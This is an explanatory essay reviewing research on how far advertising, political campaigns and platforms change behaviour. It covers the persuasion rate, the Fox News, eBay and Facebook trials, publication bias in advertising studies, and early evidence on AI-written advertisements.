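# How far advertising, political campaigns and engagement-ranked platforms can change behaviour, and what this implies for AI influence

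## What influence means and how it is measured

Advertisers, political campaigns, governments and online platforms try to change what people buy, believe and do. For about a century, researchers have measured how well they succeed, at first with coded mail-order advertisements and door-to-door interviews, and more recently with trials on over a million internet users at a time. Language models that can hold a conversation are the newest means of influence, and researchers measure their effects with the same methods and units as in the older work.

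People disagree sharply about how strong such influence is. Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard, uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for the business of collecting data on people's behaviour and selling predictions of it. She told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that these firms have moved from watching people to intervening, and now "tune, herd, and condition our behavior" towards the most profitable outcomes. In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, she argued that the most predictive data come from intervening in real life, so the firms now aim to automate people themselves.

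Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris, holds nearly the opposite view. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers. His explanation, in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), is that people check what others tell them against what they already believe and reject what clashes, unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. He concludes that the public is "largely immune to mass persuasion". An obvious objection is that minds adapted to an older world may be defenceless against clever marketing and constant propaganda. Mercier (2017) had already reviewed the evidence on religion, demagogues, campaigns and advertising with that objection in mind.

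Zuboff argues mainly from what firms build and what they intend, while Mercier argues from how the mind handles messages and how often campaigns have failed. Both could be partly right, since a firm may try to condition its users and fail, and a campaign that changes almost no one's opinion may still move enough voters to win. Further progress depends on asking how large an effect is, whom it affects, and how long it lasts.

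### From powerful propaganda to minimal effects

The same argument continued through the twentieth century. In *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) trace one line of writers, from Walter Lippmann in 1922 to J. K. Galbraith in 1967, who thought those with political or economic power could easily manipulate citizens and consumers. Communication researchers came to call the crudest version of this belief the "hypodermic" model, in which a message works like an injection and affects everyone the same way.

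Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet did most to discredit it. For *The People's Choice* (1944), they followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. Their data, archived as the *Erie County Study, 1940*, cover four groups of about 600 people. Interviewers questioned one group every month from May to November and went back to each of the others only once. Very few people changed sides. Joseph Klapper reported in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (1957) that reinforcement, or constancy of opinion, was about ten times as common in Erie County as conversion. In a later study of voters in Elmira in 1948, it was nine times as common.

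Klapper's explanation was that a message is one of many influences, most of which favour the opinions people already hold. People choose what to read and watch, notice and remember what suits them, and belong to groups that share their views. His book *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) made this the standard account, since known as "minimal effects". In 1963 he told colleagues, in an address printed as *Mass Communication Research*, that the media were "rarely, if ever, the prime mover". By then he was director of social research at the broadcaster CBS, which had an interest in that conclusion, but he had reached it before he took the job.

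The early findings are narrower than their reputation suggests. Klapper's 1957 paper expressly left out long-run effects and the marketing goals of most advertising, and Papacharissi notes in *Uses and Gratifications* that Klapper's book did not dismiss media effects but pointed to indirect and long-term ones. In *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, Lowery and De Fleur report the criticism that generalisations from Erie County are limited to one place in 1940. The study also had no unexposed group of voters for comparison, because everyone in the county lived through the same campaign. It counted a Republican who stayed a Republican as reinforced, but if she would have drifted away without the campaign, then the campaign did change her vote. Two equally strong campaigns could also cancel each other out, leaving votes as unchanged as if neither had any effect.

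### Persuasion, mobilisation and control

DellaVigna and Gentzkow define a persuasive communication as a message from a sender who has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. The definition includes plain information as well as emotional appeals, but excludes payment and coercion. Such messages can have two different effects. Persuasion in the narrow sense changes someone's mind, as when a Democrat comes to prefer the Republican candidate. Mobilisation gets someone who already agrees to act, as when a Republican who would have stayed at home votes. Both add a vote, but a campaign may be good at one and poor at the other.

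Some influence works without messages. A nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, alters behaviour by changing how choices are presented, without banning any option or changing prices much. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

Reliable control is much stronger than any of these. It requires an effect that is large, that lasts, that goes in the direction the influencer chose, and that the influencer can predict for a given person, not only for a crowd. Ordinary influence often meets only some of these conditions. A shop that moves chocolate to the till may sell more of it every week for years, though the manager can't predict which customers will buy it. A platform that uses engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to click, reply or stay, might shift its users' political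 views without anyone at the company having chosen the direction.

### Experiments and the units of an effect

Advertisers target runners with advertisements for running shoes, so people who see one may buy more shoes than people who do not, even if the advertisement has no effect. A randomised experiment removes this problem by assigning people by chance to a treatment group, which gets the message, or a control group, which does not. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the difference in their later behaviour estimates the average change the message caused, known as the average treatment effect. Online firms call such an experiment an A/B test.

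Random assignment alone is not enough to measure an effect. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) lists two further assumptions, that there is only one version of the treatment and that treating one person does not affect another. The second is hard to meet in media research because people talk to each other. If a viewer repeats an argument to a neighbour in the control group, the gap between the groups shrinks and the experiment understates the effect.

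If 40 per cent of a control group and 42 per cent of a treatment group vote, the effect is 2 percentage points (pp), the unit for a difference between two percentages. It is also a 5 per cent increase, because 2 is 5 per cent of 40. People publicising the result can choose whichever figure sounds better. Opinion studies often also use "points" for positions on a scale from 0 to 100, so a 2-point rise in how warmly people rate a candidate does not mean that the candidate's share of the vote rose by 2 percentage points.

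The estimate is also subject to error from chance. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated experiments. With 10,000 people in each group, the interval around the 2-point effect runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points. With 1,000 in each, it runs from about −2.3 to 6.3. The smaller trial could not show whether the campaign helped, did nothing or did harm, so a report that the trial "found no effect" would mean little.

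Two other units allow comparison between studies. Advertising elasticity is the percentage change in sales that follows a one per cent change in advertising. At an elasticity of 0.1, a firm that advertises 10 per cent more sells about 1 per cent more. A standardised effect is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. If ratings of a policy have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point shift is a standardised effect of 0.2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. Researchers use this unit when outcomes are measured on different scales, but it depends on the spread, so the same 5-point shift is a larger standardised effect in a group whose members gave similar ratings to begin with.

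### The persuasion rate

A raw difference in behaviour mixes the strength of a message with two other things: how many people received it, and how many were left to convince. Exposure is the term for whether, and how often, a person actually receives a message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow separate these with the persuasion rate, which estimates the share of people reached who changed their behaviour, among those who were not already going to act that way. As a formula:

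*f* = 100 × (*y*<sub>T</sub> − *y*<sub>C</sub>) / (*e*<sub>T</sub> − *e*<sub>C</sub>) × 1 / (1 − *y*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *y* is the share of the treatment group (T) or control group (C) that acts, *e* is the share that received the message, and *y*<sub>0</sub> is the share that would have acted with no message. Researchers usually cannot observe *y*<sub>0</sub>, so they use the control group's *y* instead.

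The two economists give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by only 1 percentage point. Suppose that 10 per cent of the treatment group received the mailing and that 80 per cent would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is then 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 per cent, which means that half of the people who received the mailing and would not otherwise have voted did vote.

The choice of unit can even reverse a ranking. In one experiment in their survey, a women's clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues and others 12. The extra catalogues raised the share who bought anything from 33.9 to 36.7 per cent among infrequent customers, and from 66.8 to 69.1 per cent among frequent ones. The infrequent customers responded more in percentage points, but their persuasion rate was lower, at 4.2 per cent against 6.9. That rate divides the increase by the share who would not have bought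 anything without the extra catalogues, which was about two thirds of infrequent customers and one third of frequent ones.

The measure comes from *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan's study of American television. The conservative Fox News Channel started in October 1996, and by November 2000 local cable companies carried it in about 20 per cent of the towns studied. Neighbouring companies had adopted it in different years, for reasons that seemed to have little to do with local politics. The study compares how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns, some with the channel and some without. This is a natural experiment, not a randomised one, so it depends on the two groups of towns being alike after adjusting for census and cable data. It also checks that towns which later got Fox News had not already been moving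 towards the Republicans between 1988 and 1996. An earlier draft of the paper had found no effect.

Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.42 points in a comparison of towns within the same congressional district, and by 0.69 points in a comparison within the same county. Calculating a persuasion rate also requires an estimate of how many more people watched because the channel was on cable. For the district comparison, the estimate was 12.7 per cent of residents, counting as a viewer anyone who recalled watching in the past week. About 25 per cent of adults were Republican voters, so 75 per cent remained to be convinced. The simple formula gives 0.0042 / (0.127 × 0.75), or about 4.4 per cent.

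The published figure is 3.4 per cent because it includes a correction for measuring the outcome as a share of votes cast, not of all adults. Only 56 per cent of adults voted. A Democrat who switches adds a Republican vote and removes a Democratic one, while a former non-voter only adds one. On average, each convert changes the Republican share of votes about 1.3 times as much as the Republican share of all adults. The table gives the paper's four estimates, with intervals calculated from its published standard errors.

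| Towns compared within | Who counts as a viewer | Extra viewers due to cable | Persuasion rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional district | Recalls watching in the past week | 12.7 pp | 3.4% | 0.4–6.3% |
| County | Recalls watching in the past week | 8.6 pp | 8.3% | 2.4–14.1% |
| Congressional district | Half an hour or more in a week's diary | 3.7 pp | 11.6% | 1.5–21.8% |
| County | Half an hour or more in a week's diary | 2.5 pp | 28.3% | 8.3–48.3% |

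The spread from 3 to 28 per cent comes mostly from how a viewer is defined. Under the strict definition, the same number of votes is divided by a far smaller number of viewers. A persuasion rate is therefore only as accurate as the exposure figure, which is often the least reliable number in a study. When nobody knows how many people opened a letter, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone did, which makes the result a lower bound.

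The evidence that Fox News changed votes is stronger than the evidence for exactly how many it changed. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the approximate size of the effect in 2000 with new data, and found that it grew up to 2008 as the channel gained viewers and moved further to the right. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel shifted about 200,000 votes nationwide in 2000, and thought this likely to have been decisive in so close an election. Yet this influence fell far short of control over individual voters, since on the 8.3 per cent estimate, about 11 in 12 viewers who were not already voting Republican would have voted the same way without the channel.

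Fox News also raised turnout, and the rate in the table counts non-voters who turned out for the Republicans along with Democrats who switched, though only the switchers were persuaded in the narrow sense. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate a persuasion rate for Democrats and a separate mobilisation rate for non-voters.

Jun and Lee, in *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023), prove that the usual formula does not in general estimate the true persuasion rate for any particular group of people. One reason is that the first fraction in the formula describes people who watched because the channel arrived, while the second uses the whole town to work out how many were left to convince, and keen viewers of political news may differ from the rest of their town. The derivation also assumes that a message never drives anyone away from the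 behaviour. The rate is best read as a rough common scale, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow themselves warn against treating it as a constant, since it varies with the message, the sender and the audience.

### Averages and individuals

That assumption matters because an experiment measures a net effect. A message's effect on one person is the difference between what they do after receiving it and what they would have done without it. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes. A woman who got the letter and voted might have voted anyway, and no amount of data on her will show whether she would have. By comparing groups, researchers can find the average of the individual effects, but not the effect on each person.

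*Unit Selection* (2022) explains that both observed percentages include people who would act with or without the message. The treatment group's percentage also includes people who act only because of the message, and the control group's also includes people whom the message would have put off. Subtracting the control percentage from the treatment percentage therefore leaves the share of people the message prompts to act minus the share it puts off. All three rows below give the same experimental result, with 40 per cent acting in the control group and 42 per cent in the treatment group.

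| Moved towards | Moved away | Act either way | Act in neither case | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 40% | 58% | 2 pp |
| 12% | 10% | 30% | 48% | 2 pp |
| 42% | 40% | 0% | 18% | 2 pp |

In the first row, the message changes hardly anyone's behaviour. In the second, it changes the behaviour of more than a fifth of people, but nearly half of them move in the wrong direction for the sender. The third row is absurdly extreme, but the averages alone do not rule it out. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves how far data can narrow the possibilities. With only the two averages, the share moved away from acting must be at least zero, or at least the net loss if the average effect is negative. It can be no larger than the share who act without the message or the share who do not act with it, whichever is smaller. Here those shares are 40 and 58 per cent, so the message moved at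 most 40 per cent of people away from acting.

Knowing more about people lowers the maximum share who could have been put off voting. Suppose that half the group are habitual non-voters, whose turnout rises from 5 to 7 per cent, and half are regular voters, whose turnout rises from 75 to 77 per cent. At most 5 per cent of the first half and 23 per cent of the second can have been put off, or 14 per cent of the whole group. The uncertainty disappears only in special cases. For example, if no one gives to a charity without receiving a letter, the letter cannot have stopped anyone from giving, so the net increase in donors equals the number of people it persuaded to give.

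Heterogeneity, the variation between people in how much the same message moves them, therefore affects how much control a sender has. In the second row of the table, the message is powerful, but the sender has little control over its effects unless he can tell the two kinds of people apart in advance. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) points out that average effects on online platforms are often small, so a change can harm many users even when its average effect is positive.

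Large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but they may not be common. The political scientist Alexander Coppock looked for messages that push some people one way and others the opposite way. Across 20 survey experiments on political issues, Coppock (2016) found small shifts towards the information given, in most cases still present at least ten days later, and no subgroup that moved away from it. In a draft of his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019), he makes the stronger claim that everyone who meets persuasive information updates in the same direction by about the same amount. Because a subgroup result is also an average, some scattered individuals could still have moved away from the information. But his results make large hidden movements in both directions look unlikely for this kind of message, so for political attitudes the first row is probably nearer the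 truth than the second.

However, equal shifts in opinion would not make behaviour predictable. If a message raises every voter's rating of a candidate by two points out of a hundred, only the few who were within two points of switching will change their vote. The sender cannot predict who they will be without knowing beforehand how close each voter was to switching.

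## Advertising and sales

Advertisers in the United States spent about $256 billion in 2019, including $66 billion on television, according to *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021). In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, the economists Lewis and Rao (2013) calculated that, at an earlier annual total of $173 billion, or about $500 per American, advertisers would break even only if their advertising brought in an extra $3,500 to $5,500 of sales per household each year. Some of those sales could come from rivals rather than from households spending more overall. Lewis and Rao, then at Google and Microsoft, called it an open question whether advertising has such a large effect, although firms' continued spending suggests that it works.

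### Why advertising looks stronger than it is

Online advertisements tend to reach people who were likely to buy anyway. Facebook, for example, auctions each advertising space, weighing each advertiser's bid together with its estimate of how likely the user is to click or buy. People who spend more time online also see more advertisements and have more chances to shop. Advertisements matched to a person's personality or shown inside a chatbot also tend to reach people who were already likely to buy.

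The industry has often ignored this. In 2008 the president of comScore, which supplies audience data to publishers and advertisers, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that the effect of an online advertisement was straightforward to measure by comparing the purchases of people who saw it with everyone else's. He reported a 300 per cent improvement by this method. Lewis and Rao point out that if advertisements were really that effective, their price should be at least ten times higher.

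They also show that an advertisement can be profitable even if it persuades very few people. Suppose showing someone an advertisement costs half a cent and each extra sale brings $30 in profit. The advertisement then breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than others, that difference is 600 times as large as the effect the advertiser wants to measure. Ten points is a lot for most products, but a much smaller gap can also obscure the effect. If 5 per cent of people in general would buy anyway, compared with 5.5 per cent of those who see the advertisement, the gap is still 30 times the effect.

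### The eBay experiments

Search advertising looks like a safer purchase because the advertiser pays only when someone searches for something relevant and then clicks. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested its effectiveness in field experiments at eBay.

The first experiment tested advertisements on searches that included eBay's own name, such as "ebay shoes". In March 2012 eBay stopped paying for these advertisements on the Yahoo and Microsoft search engines but kept paying on Google, which served as the comparison. About 99.5 per cent of the traffic still arrived, because people instead clicked the unpaid links to eBay in the search results. The experimenters found no measurable short-term benefit from the advertisements, since nearly all of these visitors would have come anyway.

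The second experiment was a harder test because it covered searches that named no shop, such as one for a guitar, and people making those searches might well end up elsewhere. eBay switched off its Google advertisements for all such searches in about 30 per cent of American media markets (areas that receive the same local television), left them on in the rest, and compared sales over about two months. Sales hardly changed. An ordinary regression of sales on advertising spending had implied a return of well over 1,000 per cent, but the experimental estimate was about −63 per cent (95 per cent interval −124 to −3), which means eBay got back about 37 cents in profit for each dollar it spent.

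The average effect combined different results for different customers. The advertisements increased purchases by new users and by people who rarely bought from eBay. They had no detectable effect on people who had bought three or more times in the past year, but these regular customers clicked on them often and accounted for most of the cost. This suggests that the advertisements worked mainly by informing people. They told or reminded some people that eBay sold what they wanted, which regular customers already knew.

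eBay was unusually well known, so the result does not carry over directly to a small shop that few people have heard of. The experiments also measured short-term sales only. But they show that a large firm with good data had badly misjudged what its advertising did.

### Facebook's trials against its own data

An advertising platform has far more detailed records than eBay's analysts had, perhaps enough to correct for who sees which advertisement. In a 2019 study, Brett Gordon, Florian Zettelmeyer and colleagues at Facebook tested this with 15 randomised trials. Each trial had between 2 million and 150 million users, according to slides by Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016), and Facebook withheld the advertisement from a random control group. The researchers then set that group aside and tried to reach the trial's result by comparing people who saw the advertisement with people who could have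 seen it but did not. The commonly used methods for making this comparison often gave the wrong answer.

Fifteen trials might have been an unrepresentative sample, and better methods had since become available. In *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer repeated the exercise with 663 trials that American advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median trial had about 7.3 million users and lasted 30 days. The researchers had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond.

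They tried two ways of correcting for the differences between people. The first, matching, estimates each user's chance of seeing the advertisement, groups users with similar chances, and compares viewers with non-viewers within each group. The second, double machine learning, uses each user's data to predict whether they will see the advertisement and whether they will buy, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. The table compares the results with those of the trials. Lift is the percentage increase in an outcome among people who saw the advertisement, relative to what they would have done without it.

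| Outcome | Median lift in the randomised trials | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better method overstated the median effect almost fivefold and matching almost thirteenfold. The errors for single campaigns were often larger than these medians suggest. The published version, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), has slightly different medians for the trials. It puts the median error for final steps at 62 percentage points of lift, about ten times the median effect.

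Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the methods. To correct for the auction, an analyst would need the information Facebook's system had about each user at the time of each auction, and the competing bids. Facebook holds billions of auctions a day and doesn't keep those records for later analysis. The corrections worked somewhat better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, where seeing the advertisement and intending to buy overlap most.

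These trials are relevant to Zuboff's claim that platforms have moved from predicting behaviour to shaping it. Most of what looked like influence over purchases was prediction, because Facebook was good enough at finding likely buyers to mislead even analysts who had thousands of facts about every user. The advertisements did have a modest effect. If 1 per cent of viewers would have bought a product anyway, a 5 per cent lift means one extra buyer for every 2,000 people who saw the advertisement. The lift was measured only for large advertisers that chose to run trials, and they may differ from other advertisers.

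### Why a profitable campaign is hard to tell from a worthless one

Randomised trials remove the problem of selection, but they often cannot establish whether a campaign made money. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 trials, 19 with large retailers and six with financial firms, in which the companies spent a total of $2.8 million on advertisements. In any fortnight, most people buy nothing from a given retailer and a few spend hundreds of dollars. The standard deviation of sales per person was typically about ten times the average, which makes an advertisement's effect hard to detect.

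Their worked example uses the median figures from the retail trials. A two-week campaign costs 14 cents per person. Sales average $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, and half of each extra dollar of sales is gross profit. To earn a return of 25 per cent, the campaign must bring in 17.5 cents of gross profit per person, and therefore 35 cents of sales. That would be a 5 per cent increase in sales. Whether a trial is likely to detect it depends on the expected *t*-statistic, which is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error:

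*t* = √(*N*/2) × Δ/σ

Here *N* is the number of people in each group, Δ is the difference in average sales and σ is the standard deviation. With a million people in each group, *t* is √500,000 × 0.35/75, or 3.3, and the trial would detect the effect about 95 per cent of the time. With 100,000 in each group, *t* is only 1.04, and the trial would miss this very successful campaign about three times in four.

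The calculation so far covers only whether the campaign had any effect on sales. To find out whether the money was well spent, a manager must be able to distinguish a rise of 35 cents per person from the 28 cents at which the campaign would just break even, in data with a standard deviation of $75. The next table applies the formula to the same campaign and gives the number of people a trial would need for an expected *t* of 3, which means about a nine in ten chance of a clear answer.

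| True return | Possibility to rule out | Difference in sales per person | People needed, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | The campaign had no effect | 35 cents | 1.7 million |
| 50% | The campaign only broke even | 14 cents | 10 million |
| 10% | The campaign only broke even | 2.8 cents | 260 million |
| 5% | The campaign only broke even | 1.4 cents | 1 billion |

The sample size in the last row is about three times the population of the United States. Yet a 5 per cent return in two weeks comes to more than 100 per cent over a year, which would be excellent for almost any other investment.

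The published version of *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that in the 25 real trials, the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. A campaign with an estimated return of zero might therefore have lost half its cost or earned 50 per cent. Only three of the trials were large enough to distinguish reliably between a return of 50 per cent and breaking even, and none could distinguish 10 per cent from breaking even. To do so, the median retail trial would have had to be 61 times larger, and the median trial for a financial firm 1,241 times larger. The figure for financial firms is so high because very few people open an account and those who do are worth a great deal.

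The same arithmetic explains why analysts without a control group make such large errors. In the worked example, the campaign accounts for about five millionths of the variation in sales between people. An analyst who leaves out a minor habit that affects both browsing and shopping can easily introduce an error many times larger than the campaign's effect.

Lewis and Rao add that their results may not hold for small firms or new products, whose sales can start so low that an effective campaign is easy to see. At a large firm, a manager who says that the last campaign earned a 20 per cent return probably can't know that. But a trial that finds no effect doesn't show that the campaign lost money, because a campaign can pay for itself with an effect too small for most trials to detect.

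### Television advertising for 288 brands

Years of sales data for many brands can show a pattern that is seldom clear from one campaign. Shapiro and colleagues studied 288 of the 500 best-selling brands in American supermarkets, drugstores and similar shops from 2010 to 2014. For each brand, they compared weekly sales in up to 12,671 stores with how much television advertising people nearby had seen.

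Firms buy as much as 80 per cent of their television time well in advance, often in bulk through agencies, and later add whatever slots are available at a good price. The week in which an advertisement runs in a particular city therefore depends partly on luck, and the study relies on this because the advertising was not randomly assigned. The statistical model adjusts for lasting differences between stores, seasonal patterns and national changes from month to month, and treats the remaining variation in advertising as effectively random. That assumption would fail if firms reacted quickly to local changes in demand. As a check, the researchers compared counties on either side of the border between two media markets, where similar shoppers saw different amounts of advertising, and found almost the same results.

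The median elasticity was 0.014 and the mean was 0.023. At the median, a firm that doubles its advertising sells about 1 per cent more. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. About 26 per cent were clearly positive and 7 per cent clearly negative.

The median brand spends 2.8 per cent of its sales revenue on television advertising, so at an elasticity of 0.014, an extra $100 of advertising brings in about $50 of sales (100 × 0.014/0.028). If 30 per cent of that is profit for the manufacturer, the firm gets back $15 and loses $85. Instead of this rough calculation, the researchers estimated, for every brand, what would happen if the firm advertised as usual but skipped a given week. At a 30 per cent margin, the median return on a week's advertising was −88 per cent. The return was negative for more than 80 per cent of brands at every margin the researchers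 considered plausible.

Advertising looks more profitable when the alternative is to stop altogether, because the first advertisements achieve more than the last ones. At the same margin, the whole advertising schedule made money for 34 per cent of brands. The return was clearly positive for 12 per cent of brands and clearly negative for 30 per cent, and for the other 58 per cent it could have been either. The evidence that firms advertise too much is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they should not advertise at all.

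Advertisers can point out that nearly all 288 brands were established products such as soft drinks, which most shoppers have known since childhood. Shapiro and colleagues agree that their findings may not apply to new products, and the results for eBay's new users give some reason to expect larger effects when people know less about what is being advertised.

Another reply is that advertising builds a brand over many years. The study allows for effects delayed by up to a year. Its main version assumes that advertising keeps 90 per cent of its effect from one week to the next, so half is gone in about seven weeks. The results were similar when the researchers estimated this rate from the data. But the study could not detect the effect of a reputation that Coca-Cola built over decades, because it would count as part of the brand's normal sales. AdExchanger's *How Often Does Advertising Really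 Pay Off*, a trade-press response to the study, raises the possibility that advertising also makes customers less sensitive to price and so lets a brand charge more. The study's profit calculations would miss this too, because they hold prices constant.

These replies could be right, but they are hard to test, because a trial that ran for years would pick up years of unrelated variation in purchases along with a slowly accumulating effect. The burden of proof is also unusual, since the claim is that advertising with no visible effect on sales this year will have a valuable one later.

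### Published estimates and publication bias

Earlier reviews reported much larger effects. Assmus, Farley and Lehmann (1984) collected 128 estimates from 22 studies and found an average short-run elasticity of 0.22. Later reviews put the long-run figure above 0.15, at least six times the mean for the 288 brands. In an earlier draft of their study, *Generalizable and Robust TV Advertising Effects* (2019), Shapiro and colleagues argue that much of this difference comes from publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish or discard results depending on what they show.

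Advertising is especially open to this bias. The true effects are small, so unbiased estimates for single brands will often come out near zero or negative by chance. A reviewer who believes advertising must work because firms spend so much on it will take such an estimate as a sign of faulty methods. Researchers may expect that reaction and never submit the paper. The published estimates then reinforce the reviewer's belief and make the next small estimate look even more suspicious.

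Shapiro and colleagues had estimates for every brand in their sample, so they could imitate selective publication. When they kept only the positive and statistically significant estimates, the average rose about fivefold. Poor methods also contributed to high estimates. When the researchers ignored differences between stores, seasons and months, the mean elasticity for all 288 brands was nearly twice as high.

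| Evidence | Average elasticity |
|---|---|
| 128 published estimates, reviewed in 1984 | 0.22 (short run) |
| Later reviews of published estimates | above 0.15 |
| 288 brands, positive and significant estimates only | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Randomised cable-television tests, 1982–88, established products | 0.05 |
| 288 brands, without the main corrections | 0.042 |
| 288 brands, all estimates, with corrections | 0.023 |

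The best evidence from before the internet comes from cable tests, in which a research company sent different advertisements to different households in the same town and tracked what they bought. Lodish and colleagues (1995) summarised these tests, and Shapiro and colleagues think it very unlikely that anyone had selected them for their results. Campbell's Soup also ran 19 advertising experiments, most of which varied how much it advertised. Only one of the tests of quantity changed sales by a statistically significant amount, and the gain did not cover the extra cost.

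A follow-up by Hu and colleagues (2007) covered 241 television tests from 1989 to 2003 and found larger effects than Lodish and colleagues had, mainly in the tests after 1995. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that firms with disappointing results had stopped testing by then, which would leave the more successful advertisers in the sample. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence for it. The older cable tests were small, with at most about 3,000 households each. Advertising may also have become less effective since the 1980s, so publication bias may not explain the whole gap. Publication bias is still a good reason to distrust any average of published advertising effects that has no protection against it.

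### Why firms keep spending

If so much advertising loses money, firms have been making an expensive mistake for a long time. Shapiro and colleagues used commercial data that the firms can also buy, so the firms probably do not have better evidence that they have kept private. Based on conversations with managers, they suggest a combination of causes for this mistake. Managers and consultants whose jobs depend on advertising have little reason to show that it fails. Many of them sincerely believe that it works, and discount any analysis that suggests otherwise. The analyses they see also often overstate its effect, for the reasons that misled eBay.

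The economist Steven Levitt gave the example, in the Freakonomics podcast episode *Does Advertising Actually Work?*, of a company that advertised in every market every Sunday and refused to stop in some of them as a test. Levitt said the managers did not want to explain why they had wasted $200 million a year for the past 15 years. This is one man's recollection of an unnamed firm, but it fits what the studies found.

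Competition can punish such waste only if someone can detect it. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend very different amounts on advertising, which they argue is to be expected when results are too uncertain to show which firms are right. The data on the 288 brands offer little general support for another common explanation, that firms keep advertising because a rival would take their customers if they stopped. The effect of the leading competitor's advertising on a brand's sales varied widely but centred on roughly zero, perhaps because a rival's advertisements also remind people to buy that kind of product.

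The billions that companies spend on online influence are therefore weaker evidence that it works than people often assume. Companies would pay for it if they believed it worked, and for decades they have had trouble finding out whether it does.

### Advertisements written by AI

Shapiro and colleagues do not rule out that better-written or better-targeted advertisements would earn more. Language models now make it easy to write many versions of an advertisement and learn from the ones that succeed. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang and colleagues at Meta, Facebook's parent company, used records of past advertisements to teach a model which wording attracts clicks. In a ten-week randomised trial with about 35,000 advertisers, one group got suggestions from this model and the other from an existing model that had only learned to imitate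 good examples.

The new model raised the share of views that led to a click by 6.7 per cent. If 1 per cent of views had led to a click before, that would be about one more click for every 1,500 views. For a platform of Facebook's size, this is worth a lot of money. But even with 35,000 advertisers, the evidence was only moderately strong (*p* = 0.03), as chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 per cent of the time. The trial also compared one AI system with another, so it does not show how either compared with a human copywriter.

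Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had people make advertisements for a think tank, either in pairs or with an AI agent, and then ran the advertisements online, where they got about five million views. People working with AI wrote better text, while pairs of people produced better images. Advertisements with better text or images got more clicks.

Neither trial measured sales. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2013) notes that clicks are the best known of the new measures that came with online advertising. A model can learn from clicks quickly because they are plentiful and immediate. Purchases are rarer and vary far more, so a model would need much more data to learn which wording causes them. Without that data, a system that learns from clicks may become very good at attracting people who would have visited anyway, as eBay's advertisements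 on its own name did.

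## Political campaigns, persuasion and turnout

Political campaigning resembles commercial advertising, except that voters all choose at about the same time and most made up their minds long before. A campaign can win votes by persuading people or by mobilising its supporters. Persuading an opponent's voter to switch sides changes the margin by two votes, twice as much as turning out a supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home.

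Persuasion is also harder to measure than turnout. In the United States, public records show who voted, so researchers can check whether each person in an experiment voted. But ballots are secret, so researchers have to ask people how they voted, or compare results between precincts, the small districts in which officials count votes.

### Field experiments on candidate choice

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements in American elections, and added nine new ones. When campaigns contacted people within two months of a general election, the average effect on candidate choice was 0.13 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one voter in 800, or one in 180 at the upper end of the interval. Kalla and Broockman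 conclude that the best estimate of the effect is zero.

Doorstep conversations seemed the most likely to work, but earlier studies of personal contact were too small to show whether they did. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran their own experiments with Working America, which canvasses voters across the country. The organisation first recruited voters by mail for an online survey on dozens of subjects, so that they would not connect the survey with the later visit. Canvassers then visited them and delivered either a political message or an unrelated one, chosen at random. For the political message, they asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then explained the candidates' records on it. The researchers compared only people who had opened the door, which avoided the uncertainty in most campaign studies about who received the message.

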